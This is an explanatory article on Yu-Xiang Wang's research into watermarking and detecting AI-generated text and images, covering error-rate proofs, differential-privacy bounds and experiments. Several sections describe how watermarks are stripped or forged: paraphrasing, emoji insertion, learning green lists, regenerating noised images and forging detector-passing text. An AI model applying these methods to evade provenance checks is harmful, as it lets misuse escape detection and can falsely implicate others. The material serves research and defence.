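# Yu-Xiang Wang on provable guarantees against the misuse of language models, and their limits

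## What Wang argues and what he means by a guarantee

Yu-Xiang Wang is a machine-learning theorist at the University of California, San Diego. He works on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised procedure can reveal about its input, and on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output that a detector with the right key can find later. He and his co-authors use the mathematics of differential privacy to prove how little watermarks change a model's writing and, for images, when an attacker can remove them. This work is motivated by misuse, such as people using language models to write fake news, scams and homework. A teacher or editor who wants to know where a text came from can either guess from the text itself or look for a signal that the model's owner planted in it. Wang argues for the planted signal because it is possible to prove results about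 its error rates.

Wang earned his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, spent a year as a scientist at Amazon AI and taught at UC Santa Barbara before moving to San Diego in 2024. *Yu-Xiang Wang's Homepage* lists two aims for his group, which are to design algorithms "with provable guarantees" and to solve societal problems such as data privacy and "abuse prevention". With Lei Li and Xuandong Zhao, his most frequent co-authors on watermarking, he taught *Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024), a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the autumn of 2025 he taught a graduate course, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), which covered topics including jailbreaks, data poisoning and AI detectors, with three lectures on watermarks.

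### The case against guessing

A post-hoc detector is a classifier that predicts from style or statistics whether a text or image is AI-made, without relying on a planted signal. Its false positive rate (Type I error in statistics) is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate (Type II error) is the share of machine texts it misses. For a watermark detector, these rates are the share of unwatermarked texts it wrongly flags and the share of watermarked texts it misses.

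OpenAI trained its own detector on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topics, and set the threshold so that it would seldom label human writing as machine-generated. Wang (2025) describes its weaknesses in *Lecture 13 Towards Detecting AI Generated Content*. It was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did worse outside English, missed machine text that someone had edited, and could not judge predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. OpenAI had withdrawn the detector by 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Other detectors need no training. One of these, DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the source model then assigns it a lower probability. It relies on the hypothesis that text generated by a model is near a local maximum of that model's probability function.

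Wang draws the sweeping conclusion from such cases that training classifiers to detect AI text is "bound to fail". The remark comes from *Advances in Watermarking Large Language Models*, an undated talk that cites papers from 2024. In another talk, *On Watermarking Generative AI in Generative AI Era*, Wang calls the detectors far from satisfactory and adds that "they can never be".

His main reason is distribution shift, which occurs when a classifier is applied to texts unlike those it was trained on. In *Safety in Generative AI*, the opening lecture of the course, Wang (2025) says that machine learning is only "guaranteed to work" when the training data and the new data come from the same distribution. This is rarely true for AI detection, since new models appear, users change their prompts and some people try to evade detection. In one example, researchers trained a detector on images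 from a single generator, ProGAN, and it also detected images from ten others. However, it relied on artefacts of one family of neural networks, and Wang asks what happens once image generators stop using that architecture, as some diffusion models have. For homework, he asks his students to break detectors by disguising machine text and by writing something themselves that a detector will flag.

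Distribution shift also harms people. Wang's slides repeatedly cite *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). The detectors of that time were highly accurate on their own test sets but too often wrongly flagged these writers' work as AI-generated. The products have since changed, so the measurement is out of date, but it shows how an average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group.

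The third reason concerns control. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking that Wang co-wrote, observes that no theory bounds the false positives of post-hoc detectors. According to the survey, researchers know the detectors' error rates only from measurements on limited datasets, and the reported rates seldom fall below 1 in 1,000.

Wang's forecast that detectors are "bound to fail" is too strong as a claim about accuracy, and he has moved away from it. By November 2025 he was telling his class that detectors "do work to some extent". A week later Wang (2025), in *Lecture 14 Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, summed up that they "do not quite work". Test results from his own circle are mixed. Li (2024), in *Watermarking and AI detection*, reports that performance varies between detectors and that having a language model rewrite the text helps it escape detection. In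 theory, a classifier must fail only if human and machine text become statistically identical. As long as they differ, a good enough classifier can use the difference, and longer texts give it more evidence. A commercial detector with very few errors on a large and varied test would refute the forecast.

Such a detector would still have no guaranteed bound on its error for the next writer. Wang asks his students whether a detector's 99.9% confidence that an assignment is AI-generated is strong enough evidence. On a generous reading, the figure means a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If a university screened 10,000 honest essays and 10 dishonest ones at that rate, and the detector caught every cheat, it would flag about 20 students, and about half of them would be innocent. The generous reading may also be wrong, because a classifier's confidence is its own estimate, and OpenAI's detector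 was poorly calibrated on data unlike its training set.

Post-hoc detectors can have a proved bound on false positives, contrary to the survey's claim that theory offers them nothing. Suppose a detector scores 999 essays by human writers and from then on flags an essay only if it scores higher than all of them. The next human essay from the same population has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, however bad the classifier is. But a student who learned English last year may not belong to the population that supplied the 999 essays. In that case the bound no longer holds, and nobody is warned. So the real dispute is about which assumption a bound rests on and whether anyone can make sure it holds.

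### Where a watermark's error rate comes from

Wang and his co-authors set out their text watermark in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023). They claim that a watermark can "prove — rather than predict" the origin of a text. In their scheme, a secret key picks a random part of the vocabulary, say half, as the green list. The scheme pushes the model slightly towards green tokens (words or pieces of words), and the detector counts them.

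In any human text of 100 different tokens, about 50 will turn out green, because the author did not know the key. Only about 1 key in 25,000 would make 70 or more of them green. This holds whether the author is a native speaker, a poet or a lawyer, because the chance comes entirely from the draw of the key. Wang and his fellow presenters call this a "distribution-free" false positive rate in the slides of *Watermarking for Large Language Models*, a 2024 tutorial at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The rate depends on the assumption that someone drew the key at random and kept it from the writer. The model's operator can make this assumption true, which nobody can do for the assumption that future essays will resemble past ones.

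The rate of 1 in 25,000 is an average over draws of the key, but an operator draws a key once and then uses it for a long time. A human text that the key wrongly flags will be flagged again at every later check. A writer who keeps returning to the same vocabulary may also be flagged repeatedly, because the chance of a false flag is not independent for each essay. Zhao and his co-authors suggest changing the green list from time to time to stop attackers from learning it, which would also spread this risk.

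The word "prove" also covers less than a reader might expect, because a watermark detector only tests whether a text came from one particular watermarked model. When the count of green tokens is low, Wang has the detector return "No conclusive evidence", since the text may come from a person or from any other model. The best reply from defenders of post-hoc detection is that a classifier needs no cooperation from the company that made the model. Wang (2025) gave his students a version of this argument in *Lecture 16 Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond*, which presents a critic's claim that watermarks are of little use against attackers who can turn to open-source models. The critic has a point, and proving a better theorem about the watermark would not resolve it.

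### The parts of a guarantee

In these papers, a guarantee is a mathematical statement with four parts: a definition of success, a class of adversaries, a set of assumptions and a bound. Leaving out any part makes the claim sound stronger than it is.

The definition in the 2023 paper describes a watermarking scheme as two algorithms. *Watermark* takes a language model and returns a modified model together with a key. *Detect* takes the key and a suspect text and returns 1 or 0. Zhao and colleagues then write down what a good scheme has to achieve:

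- **Quality.** For any fixed prompt and preceding text, the probabilities of the next token differ from the original model's by at most a stated distance.
- **False positives.** For any fixed text that does not depend on the key, the chance that *Detect* returns 1 is at most α.
- **False negatives.** For a text from the watermarked model, the chance that *Detect* returns 0 is at most β, a number that depends on the prompt and the model.
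- **Security.** With probability at least 1 − ε, an attacker who starts from a detected text either gets caught or has to make at least η edits.

The last requirement depends on what an adversary can do. Zhao and his co-authors let the adversary query the model, hold any side information and use unlimited computing power. They limit only the edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. This limit matters more in practice than the powers they allow, because someone who asks an unwatermarked model to paraphrase a text may change nearly every token and keep the meaning. They admit that edit distance does not capture this attack.

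The assumptions are about the text. Wang illustrates them with a prompt that asks a model to repeat "Goal!" 500 times like a football commentator. The model has no real choice of words, so its output cannot carry a hidden signal. The bound on false negatives therefore requires enough entropy, meaning enough uncertainty about which token comes next. The bound on false positives holds without assumptions about the model, although it weakens for highly repetitive texts.

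The remaining part of a guarantee is the bound, which is a number or a formula. If the assumptions hold, both error rates for this watermark shrink exponentially as the text gets longer and more varied.

### Differential privacy, from a coin to a curve

Cryptographers and statisticians developed differential privacy to publish facts about a group without exposing its members. Suppose a survey asks students whether they have cheated in an exam, and each student secretly randomises the answer, telling the truth with probability 3/4 and giving the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A student who cheated then says "yes" with probability 0.75, and one who didn't says "yes" with probability 0.25. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of student as from the other, so it gives only weak evidence about whether a particular student cheated.

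The general definition, which Brown University's *CSCI 1515 Applied Cryptography* gives in its standard form, puts a cap on that ratio. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one person's row. M is differentially private if, for every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ T] + δ.

The same must hold with D₁ and D₂ exchanged. The number δ is a small allowance for rare failures; when it is zero, the privacy is called "pure". In the survey, δ is zero and e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If ε were also zero, the output would be equally likely under both datasets and would not help a snoop tell them apart. In *Lecture 12 Existential Threats*, Wang (2025) says that a model trained with differential privacy behaves as if any individual news article or photograph had not been in its training data.

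The cap on ratios also limits how reliably an investigator can tell from one survey answer whether a student cheated. Flagging every "yes" wrongly accuses 25% of the honest students and misses 25% of the cheaters. If the investigator will tolerate wrongly accusing only 5% of the honest students, the best available rule is to flag one "yes" in five at random, which misses 85% of the cheaters.

No other rule can do better. To see why, let T be the set of answers that the investigator flags. Under the definition, the chance of flagging a cheat is at most e^ε times the chance of flagging an honest student, which here gives a limit of 3 × 5% = 15%. In general, a test with false positive rate α must have a false negative rate of at least 1 − e^ε·α. The lowest false negative rate that any test can reach, as a function of α, is called the trade-off function. No detector can beat it, however much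 computing power it has.

A variant called Gaussian differential privacy takes this curve from the standard problem of deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one of the same width centred on μ. Its trade-off function is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smaller μ is, the closer the test comes to blind guessing.

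Neither view requires the two inputs to be datasets about people, and Wang and his co-authors apply them to watermarks. If D₁ is the original model and D₂ is the watermarked model, a small ε means that the watermark barely alters the choice of each token, which protects the quality of the user's text. Wang labels the text watermark's quality bound "pure Differential Privacy" for this reason. If the inputs are instead a watermarked and an unwatermarked image, each after an attack, the trade-off function limits how well any detector can still find the watermark. The proof that faint image watermarks can be removed takes this form.

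Zhao, Li and Wang (2024), in *Permute-and-Flip*, borrow from privacy research even more directly. They study decoders, the procedures that choose the next token from a model's logits (its scores for each possible next token). They call a decoder L-robust if shifting every logit by at most δ changes the logarithm of any token's probability by at most L·δ. Here δ is the limit on the shift, whereas earlier it was the allowance for failure. Ordinary sampling at temperature T, the setting that controls how random the choice is, satisfies the definition with L = 2/T, which they derive from a theorem about private data release that McSherry and Talwar published in 2007. Their own decoder also comes from the privacy literature, though none of the proofs in these cases keeps anyone's data private.

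### How far the claim goes

In his lectures on detectors, watermarks and existential risk, Wang does not go so far as to say that a tool against misuse needs a proved guarantee to deserve trust. The closest he comes is a line in the ACL slides, which he shares with his co-presenters, that a watermark's false positive rate "should be distribution-free, and controllable". This requirement covers only one error rate of one tool. In the course, Wang also reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broader call for "safety with formal (provable) guarantees", but he includes it in a list of proposals alongside an off switch and a halt to AI development, and does not endorse it there. His homepage lists provable guarantees and abuse prevention as separate aims.

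The stronger doctrine is therefore an inference from his practice, which supports it only in part. He and his co-authors try to prove theorems where that is feasible and run experiments where it is not. They distinguish proven results from experimental ones, as when Wang describes the text watermark as "provably robust to edits and empirically robust to paraphrasing too".

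## What the text watermarks are proved to do, and where the proofs stop

Zhao, Ananth, Li and Wang call their green-list watermark Unigram-Watermark. The green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and the remaining tokens form the red list. Before each token, the software adds a constant δ to the logits of all green tokens. To check a text of n tokens, the detector turns the count of green ones into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give:

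z = (green tokens − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

The detector reports a watermark if z is above a threshold. It needs the key, but not the model or the prompt. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and suggested a threshold of 6. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, δ = 2 raises the green share to about 88%. A 200-token text then has about 176 green tokens and a z-score near 10.8, while human text of that length averages 100 green tokens and a z-score of zero.

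The scheme simplifies one that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published earlier in 2023. Theirs draws a new green list for every token, using the preceding token as a seed. Replacing one word can therefore lower the count of green tokens by two, because it also changes the green list for the next word. Swapping every other word for a synonym defeats the detector. The simplified scheme uses one fixed list, so each replacement lowers the count by at most one.

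A fixed list is easier for outsiders to learn. Zhao and his co-authors accept this because they consider robustness "the single most important feature of a watermarking scheme in practice". Wang says in his slides that robustness matters because people crop, reorder and polish generated text even when they aren't trying to hide anything. The fixed list also withstands the emoji attack, in which a student asks for an essay with an emoji between every two words and then deletes the emojis. Deleting them doesn't change which of the remaining words are green in Unigram-Watermark, whereas in Kirchenbauer's scheme each word's green list depended on a deleted emoji.

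### How much the watermark changes the writing

The quality guarantee uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its order, α, sets how heavily large discrepancies count (the papers also use α, separately, for the false positive rate). For every prompt, preceding text and green list, the divergence between the watermarked and original next-token distributions is at most min(δ, αδ²/8).

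The proof uses a result from differential privacy. The watermark multiplies the probability of every green token by one factor and that of every red token by a smaller one, and the logarithms of the two factors differ by exactly δ. Privacy researchers had already shown that if all the shifts in log-probability lie within a band of width δ, the divergence stays below αδ²/8.

At δ = 2, the bound still allows sizable changes in token probabilities. For α = 1, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound is 0.5 per token. For infinite α, it limits the change in any single token's probability to a factor of e², or about 7.4. A green token's probability rises by nearly that factor when the model had put almost all its probability on red tokens. When the model had split its probability evenly between green and red, green tokens become about 1.8 times as likely as before and red ones about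 a quarter as likely. Crowd workers rated the quality of watermarked and unwatermarked text about equally, giving 100 texts of each kind averages of 3.665 and 3.660 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The divergence adds up over a text, so a watermark that barely affects each token can still be detectable. For 200 tokens the Kullback–Leibler bound is 100, which is large enough for someone with the key to tell the two models apart almost without error. The bound also implies that no detector can work reliably on far fewer than 1/δ² tokens. Unigram-Watermark needs that many, up to a logarithmic factor.

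### False alarms and misses

The theorem on false positives covers any text whose author did not know the key. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the green list (α is now the false positive rate),

z ≤ √(64V·ln(9/α)/(1 − γ)) + 16C·ln(9/α)/√(nγ(1 − γ)).

Here C is the number of times the most common token occurs, and V is the sum of the squared token counts divided by n. Both equal 1 if no token repeats.

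In this formula, the error falls exponentially as the threshold rises, but the constants are too large for the formula to be useful for an essay. For 200 different tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, it gives a threshold of about 45, while a text of only green tokens would score 14.1, so the formula cannot justify the threshold of 6. If no token repeats, one can calculate the risk directly from the random draw, and fewer than one key in a billion would give such a text a z-score above 6. If ten tokens occur ten times each and another hundred occur once, the risk rises to about 1 key in 240, because the colour of each repeated token counts ten times.

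Zhao and his co-authors offer a remedy in an appendix, a detector that counts each distinct token only once. They tried it on 6,200 unwatermarked texts with different green lists, and the measured false positive rates closely matched the intended ones. But it is less sensitive than the ordinary detector. After ChatGPT had rewritten watermarked text from LLaMA-13B, it caught 67.9% of the text on one dataset, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary detector.

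False negatives are harder to bound, because the watermark works only when the model has a real choice of words. The theorem measures that choice by the chance that two independent draws of the next token would match, averaged over the text. With the usual settings and 200 tokens, it ensures an expected z-score of 6 only if this average is below about 9%. At any step where the model gives one token a probability of one half, the chance of a match is at least 25%. The theorem is therefore informative only for very open-ended writing. A stronger version bounds the false negative rate itself, but it contains an unspecified constant. In the paper's experiments, the detector caught between 94.3% and 100% of watermarked texts at a threshold of 6, depending on the model and dataset.

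The theorem also assumes "homophily", which means that favouring green tokens now does not make them rarer later. This is usually reasonable, since models tend to reuse words. But it can fail if, for example, a prompt asks for a random colour and then a poem that never names it. If the word "green" is on the green list, the watermark makes the model more likely to pick that colour, and the instruction then keeps the word out of the poem.

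### Counting edits

The guarantee on edits needs no assumption about the language model because it follows from arithmetic. A watermarked text of 200 tokens, 178 of them green, has a z-score of about 11.0. If an attacker replaces 35 green tokens with red ones, 143 green tokens remain and the z-score is still 6.08. One more replacement lowers it to 5.94, and the text escapes detection. Wang points out that knowing the green list does not help the attacker beat this limit, since no single edit can remove more than one green token. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, 18 replacements could be enough.

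The general theorem contains an apparent slip. As printed, it states that η edits lower the z-score by at most the larger of (1 + γ/2)η/√n and (1 − γ/2)η/√(n − η). For 36 edits in the example, this would keep the z-score at 7.85 or above, but calculating it from the definition gives 5.94. The proof bounds a score that lacks the divisor √(γ(1 − γ)), then treats that bound as if it applied to z. The version that Zhao and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 has the same theorem and proof. With the missing factor restored, the theorem guarantees detection after 28 edits in this example, whereas the printed formula gives 56. The slip does not affect the conclusion that the number of edits a watermark can withstand grows in proportion to the length of the text.

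### Paraphrase and predictable text

Changing 35 tokens out of 200 is fairly light editing, and a paraphrase can easily change more. Zhao and colleagues list paraphrasing in their abstract among the edits they prove their watermark is robust to, but they write in an appendix that they "made no theoretical claim about paraphrasing". The appendix is correct, and the evidence on paraphrasing is experimental.

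LLaMA-7B generated texts of 200 tokens, which other models then rewrote. The OpenGen texts continue Wikipedia passages, and the LFQA texts answer questions from Reddit. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrote the texts in its more varied setting, and BART summarised them. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Rewriting by | OpenGen, Unigram | OpenGen, Kirchenbauer | LFQA, Unigram | LFQA, Kirchenbauer |
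|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT | 0.866 | 0.565 | 0.442 | 0.327 |
| DIPPER | 0.777 | 0.490 | 0.693 | 0.432 |
| BART | 0.590 | 0.342 | 0.656 | 0.457 |

The fixed list did better in every case, probably because a paraphrase keeps many names and key terms, which stay green wherever they end up. A test with random word swaps supports this. At the heaviest setting on LFQA, the chance that a watermarked text would outscore an unwatermarked one was 0.978 for Unigram-Watermark and 0.702 for Kirchenbauer's scheme. Even so, more than half of the LFQA answers escaped detection after a single request to ChatGPT. These results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how often today's much stronger models would remove the watermark.

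Predictable text, like the 500 repetitions of "Goal!", is hard to watermark even when nobody edits it. When green tokens together have a probability of 1%, setting δ to 2 raises this to only about 7%. Computer code has the same problem to a lesser degree. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes such low-entropy tasks as particularly challenging for watermarks, and Wang's slides list watermarking without entropy as an open problem.

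### Learning the list

Anyone who can collect enough output from the model can look for words that it uses more often than people do. Zhao and his co-authors tried this by gathering 700,000 tokens from a watermarked LLaMA-13B and labelling a token green if it was at least as frequent there as in human text. They measured their guesses by F1 score, which combines how many of the guesses are right with how many green tokens they find, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.755 when the human text consisted of answers to the same prompts, but only 0.463 when it was a small collection of essays by non-native speakers.

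They then used the lists to attack the watermark by replacing green words with red synonyms from a dictionary database. Even when the attack used the complete green list, a watermarked text outscored an unwatermarked one 84% of the time. The attack also made the text much worse as measured by perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text, which rose from 45 to 193. They conclude that evasion is difficult in practice. The results are good evidence against a crude attack, but an attacker could use a capable language model to choose replacements that fit the sentence. The 84% figure is also an average over all detection thresholds, so it can hide a poor detection rate at the low false positive rates that matter when a student is accused.

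The experiment leaves out forgery, in which someone makes text look watermarked although the model never wrote it. Suppose a forger guesses a token's colour correctly 70% of the time and writes 400 tokens, using only those guessed to be green. The text's expected z-score is 8. The theorem on false positives does not apply, because the forger's text depends on the key. The security requirement doesn't help either, since it covers only removal. A forger could use this to attribute a defamatory article to a particular company's model. Changing the list regularly, as the authors suggest, would slow a forger's attempts to learn it. But the operator must then check old texts against every past list, and each extra list adds another chance of a false alarm.

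Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach, in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), object that guarantees of this kind ignore how people ordinarily use a model, prompting it several times and adjusting each prompt in light of earlier answers. The definition behind Unigram-Watermark covers one prompt, one answer and a limited number of edits to that answer. An essay pasted together from ten answers differs from each of them by many edits, so the theorem on edits doesn't cover it. A detector with a fixed green list would probably still catch the essay, since the pasted sentences keep their green words. A more serious case is a user who has learned part of the list and tells the model to avoid those words. The theorem on false negatives doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the prompt is fixed before the key is drawn.

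Cryptographers have since obtained stronger results on robustness to edits using pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose output looks random and which can guide a model's choice of tokens. A construction from December 2025 provably withstands worst-case edits, even by an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power. However, the proof is for strings of bits, and the claim that the output looks random depends on a new conjecture. Newer work on forgery has mostly demonstrated attacks. Researchers estimated the secret key of another watermark, which relies on a sequence of secret numbers and a shuffled vocabulary, and used it to forge watermarked text for four language models with a high success rate.

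### Permute-and-Flip

In their next paper, Zhao, Li and Wang changed the rule by which a model picks its next token. The new rule, Permute-and-Flip, comes from research on differential privacy. Ryan McKenna and Daniel Sheldon proposed it in 2020 for choosing the best of several options without revealing too much about the data. The software shuffles the vocabulary, then flips a coin for each token in turn and outputs the first token that gets heads. The coin lands heads with probability exp((u − u*)/T), where u is the token's logit, u* is the highest logit and T is the temperature. The token with the highest logit always gets heads, so the process always ends.

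Ordinary sampling is equivalent to drawing tokens at random with replacement and flipping the same coins. Permute-and-Flip never redraws a token whose coin landed tails, which gives the best token a better chance. With only two tokens, whose logits are 1 and 0, and a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling picks the worse token 27% of the time. Permute-and-Flip picks it only if it comes first in the shuffle and its coin lands heads, which happens 18% of the time. Permute-and-Flip's expected logit is never lower than ordinary sampling's at the same temperature, and its expected shortfall from the best logit can be half as large.

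Zhao and colleagues used "robust" in the title of the paper's first version, which they posted in February 2024, but changed it to "stable" for ICLR 2025, a word less likely to mislead. Both words refer to L-robustness, the limit on how far small shifts in the logits can change a token's probability. Permute-and-Flip has the same L as ordinary sampling, so at temperature 1, shifting every logit by at most 0.1 changes any token's probability by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stability could help if poisoned data or a jailbreak disturbs the logits. Stability has no bearing on whether the content is safe, however, and a stable model can still reliably give dangerous instructions.

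Permute-and-Flip can also be carried out by dividing each logit by T, adding random noise from an exponential distribution, and choosing the token with the largest total. The watermark uses this method but replaces the random noise with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding m tokens. Someone without the key cannot feasibly tell the result from ordinary Permute-and-Flip output. Unigram-Watermark's quality guarantee limits the change for each individual key, whereas this one makes the probabilities right on average over keys. For any given key, the preceding text determines the next token.

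To detect the watermark, the software recomputes the noise for each token and adds it up. In unwatermarked text, each token contributes 1 on average and the total follows a gamma distribution, so the operator can set the false positive rate exactly. For 200 scored tokens and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234. For watermarked text in which the model chose evenly between two tokens at each step, the expected total would be 300. This precision depends on the text being independent of the key, on no sequence of m tokens occurring twice, and on the computed numbers behaving like truly random ones. In tests with several datasets and keys, the measured false positive rates closely followed the theoretical ones.

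With Llama-2-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the Permute-and-Flip detector caught 98.4% of ordinary web-style text but only 81.0% of answers to questions, where the model had less freedom. Kirchenbauer's scheme caught 99.1% and 59.6%, respectively. The perplexity of the web-style text was 8.3 with Permute-and-Flip and 16.6 with Kirchenbauer's scheme. Low perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since always taking the most likely token lowers it to 1.1 but makes the text very repetitive. Permute-and-Flip's main disadvantage compared with Unigram-Watermark is that it is more sensitive to edits. Because the noise depends on the preceding m tokens, changing one word can spoil the scores of that word and the next m, and the emoji attack works again.

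## The proof that faint image watermarks can be removed

Image watermarks face a threat much like the paraphrasing of text. If someone adds noise to a watermarked picture and has a generative model redraw it, the new picture shows the same scene without the hidden signal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, including Wang and Lei Li, first reported this in *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* (2023), from experiments on 100 photographs. The group later added a proof, and NeurIPS published the final version in 2024 as *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. The proof limits how well any detector, including those not yet invented, can find the watermark afterwards.

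### The bound on detection

In the theorem, a watermark counts as invisible if the Euclidean distance between the original and the watermarked image is at most Δ. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels' colour values. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Changing all of them by one level out of 255 gives a distance of about 887 levels, compared with 255 for changing a single value by the full range.

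The remover starts by turning the image into an internal representation, which may be a neural network's summary of the picture or simply the pixels. Random noise with standard deviation σ then goes onto every number in it. The watermark shifts the representation by at most L times the distance by which it shifted the image. L is 1 if the representation is just the pixels, and 0 if the representation drops the very detail that carries the watermark. For a detector with false positive rate ε₁, the theorem gives

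false negative rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ).

This is the trade-off function of Gaussian differential privacy, with LΔ/σ in place of μ. At 1% false positives, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If LΔ/σ is 0.86, the value in Zhao and colleagues' illustration, the difference is 1.47 and every detector misses at least about 93% of watermarked images. Flagging 1% of images at random would miss 99%. If LΔ/σ is 3, the difference is −0.67 and the bound falls to about 25%, so a good detector might still catch three-quarters of the images. The bound holds even for a detector with the secret key and a copy of the original image.

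The proof is differential privacy turned round. Noise that would hide one person's record in a dataset hides the watermark instead, and the snoop is the watermark's owner. Privacy researchers had also shown that no later processing can recover what the noise has hidden, unless it uses the original input again. It therefore makes no difference to the bound how the model redraws the picture. (The printed proof divides by σ² where it should divide by σ, but the theorem itself has the right formula.)

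The bound applies to a single image, but evidence from several images can be combined. Under Gaussian differential privacy, μ grows with the square root of the number of images. If someone posts 16 redrawn images that all once had the watermark, μ rises from 0.86 to 3.44 and the bound drops from 93% to about 13%. A platform that tests a whole account could therefore have a much better chance of detecting the watermark than one that tests a single image.

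### Whether the picture survives

Enough noise will hide any watermark, but it may also ruin the picture. Suppose a model can start from the original picture plus noise and get back to within a certain distance of the original, failing with probability δ. The companion theorem shows that if the model starts from the watermarked picture plus noise, it gets equally close to the original, with a somewhat higher probability of failure. This is because a detector could look for bad redrawings, so they can't be much more common with the watermark than without. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the formula allows a failure rate of about 0.2% when LΔ/σ is 0.86, and about 24% when it is 3. The proof uses a result on Gaussian noise that Borja Balle and Wang published in 2018 for use in privacy.

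Neither theorem ensures that a model can redraw a picture well from that much noise, and the amount can be very large. DwtDctSvd, one of the watermarks that Zhao and colleagues tested, changes a typical colour value by about 1% of its range, judging from the image quality they report. In a 512-by-512 picture, Δ is then about 9.5 times the full range of one value. If the noise is added to the pixels themselves, bringing LΔ/σ down to 0.86 would require a standard deviation about 11 times that range, which would leave at most a coarse blur of the original. Milder noise is enough only if the watermark barely changes the representation, so that L is far below 1.

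Zhao and colleagues report that neural representations substantially shrink existing watermarks. But they have no useful general bound on L for neural networks, because a tiny change in an image can cause a large change in a network's output. A designer could exploit this by making a watermark that the network amplifies.

### The tests

For the final paper, the researchers tested four pixel-level watermarks, which change pixel values only slightly, on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Before any attack, detectors set to a false positive rate of 1% reliably found the watermarks. After the images were redrawn, the detectors missed over 99% of those marked with DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL.

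The fourth watermark, StegaStamp, withstood everything except redrawing from heavy noise, which also degraded the image more. StegaStamp changes a picture about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much as the other three and leaves noticeable blurring. The theorem predicts this resistance, since multiplying Δ by 3.5 raises LΔ/σ from 0.86 to 3 if the noise stays the same. But an entry to a NeurIPS 2024 removal contest, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), later removed the watermark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality.

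These tests are better read as separate evidence of vulnerability than as confirmation of the theorem. The bound holds even for a detector that can compare the image with the original. Real detectors don't have the original, so they can fail at noise levels where the theorem gives no guarantee of removal. Some of the successful attacks also used a type of model that the proof does not strictly cover, because its noise depends on the image. The quality of the redrawn images varied, and in the first experiments redrawing worked less well on human faces and written text.

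The claim became narrower over time. In his slides, Wang writes that "any invisible watermark can be removed". The conclusion of the final paper limits this to "certain invisible watermarks", although the phrase "any pixel-based invisible watermarks" remains in another passage. "Any" is defensible for detection alone, because the bound holds for every watermark within Δ when noise is added to the pixels. It is too strong if removal must also preserve the image.

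Ordinary editing threatens watermarks much less than deliberate removal does. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) marked 500 generated images with Pixel Seal, a recent pixel-level watermark from Meta. They then compressed the images, cropped them or imitated a screenshot, and still detected the watermark in all 1,500 results.

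### Semantic watermarks

Zhao and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that Δ be small. A semantic watermark may change what a picture shows, as long as the content stays similar. Their example is Tree-Ring, a 2023 watermark for diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a picture. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern. If a user asks for an astronaut riding a horse, the marked and unmarked versions both show one, but they are visibly different pictures. The difference matters little to the user, since nobody normally sees the unmarked version.

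In the tests, detectors still found Tree-Ring in at least 99.4% of the pictures after redrawing. The theorem cannot explain this result, because its bound drops towards zero for a large Δ, which allows a good detector to exist but does not guarantee one. The evidence for semantic watermarks is therefore experimental, and later experiments have been less favourable. *OptMark* (2025) says they resist redrawing better, but that existing schemes either remained vulnerable to geometric changes or could not carry enough information. According to *FARI* (2026), some newer schemes combine two ways of marking the starting noise to compensate for the geometric weakness.

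Xuandong Zhao later helped design a semantic watermark using the pseudorandom codes that cryptographers have also applied to text. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested several removers on it in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*. The remover from Zhao's earlier paper succeeded on only 2 of 186 images, though they ran it gently enough that it changed the images less than any other remover they measured. Three other removers cleared the watermark from every image tested, and one of these also kept all 150 images in a further test close to their originals. A watermark can therefore be removable even when its Δ is too large for the theorem to apply.

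Watermarks can also be forged, which is a separate problem from removal. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) reproduces an attack by Müller and colleagues, in which someone with a single watermarked picture makes new pictures that also pass Tree-Ring's detector. The attacker needs neither the key nor special access to the generator. The paper points out that a watermark is useless as evidence of origin if outsiders can forge it, however well it survives compression and cropping.

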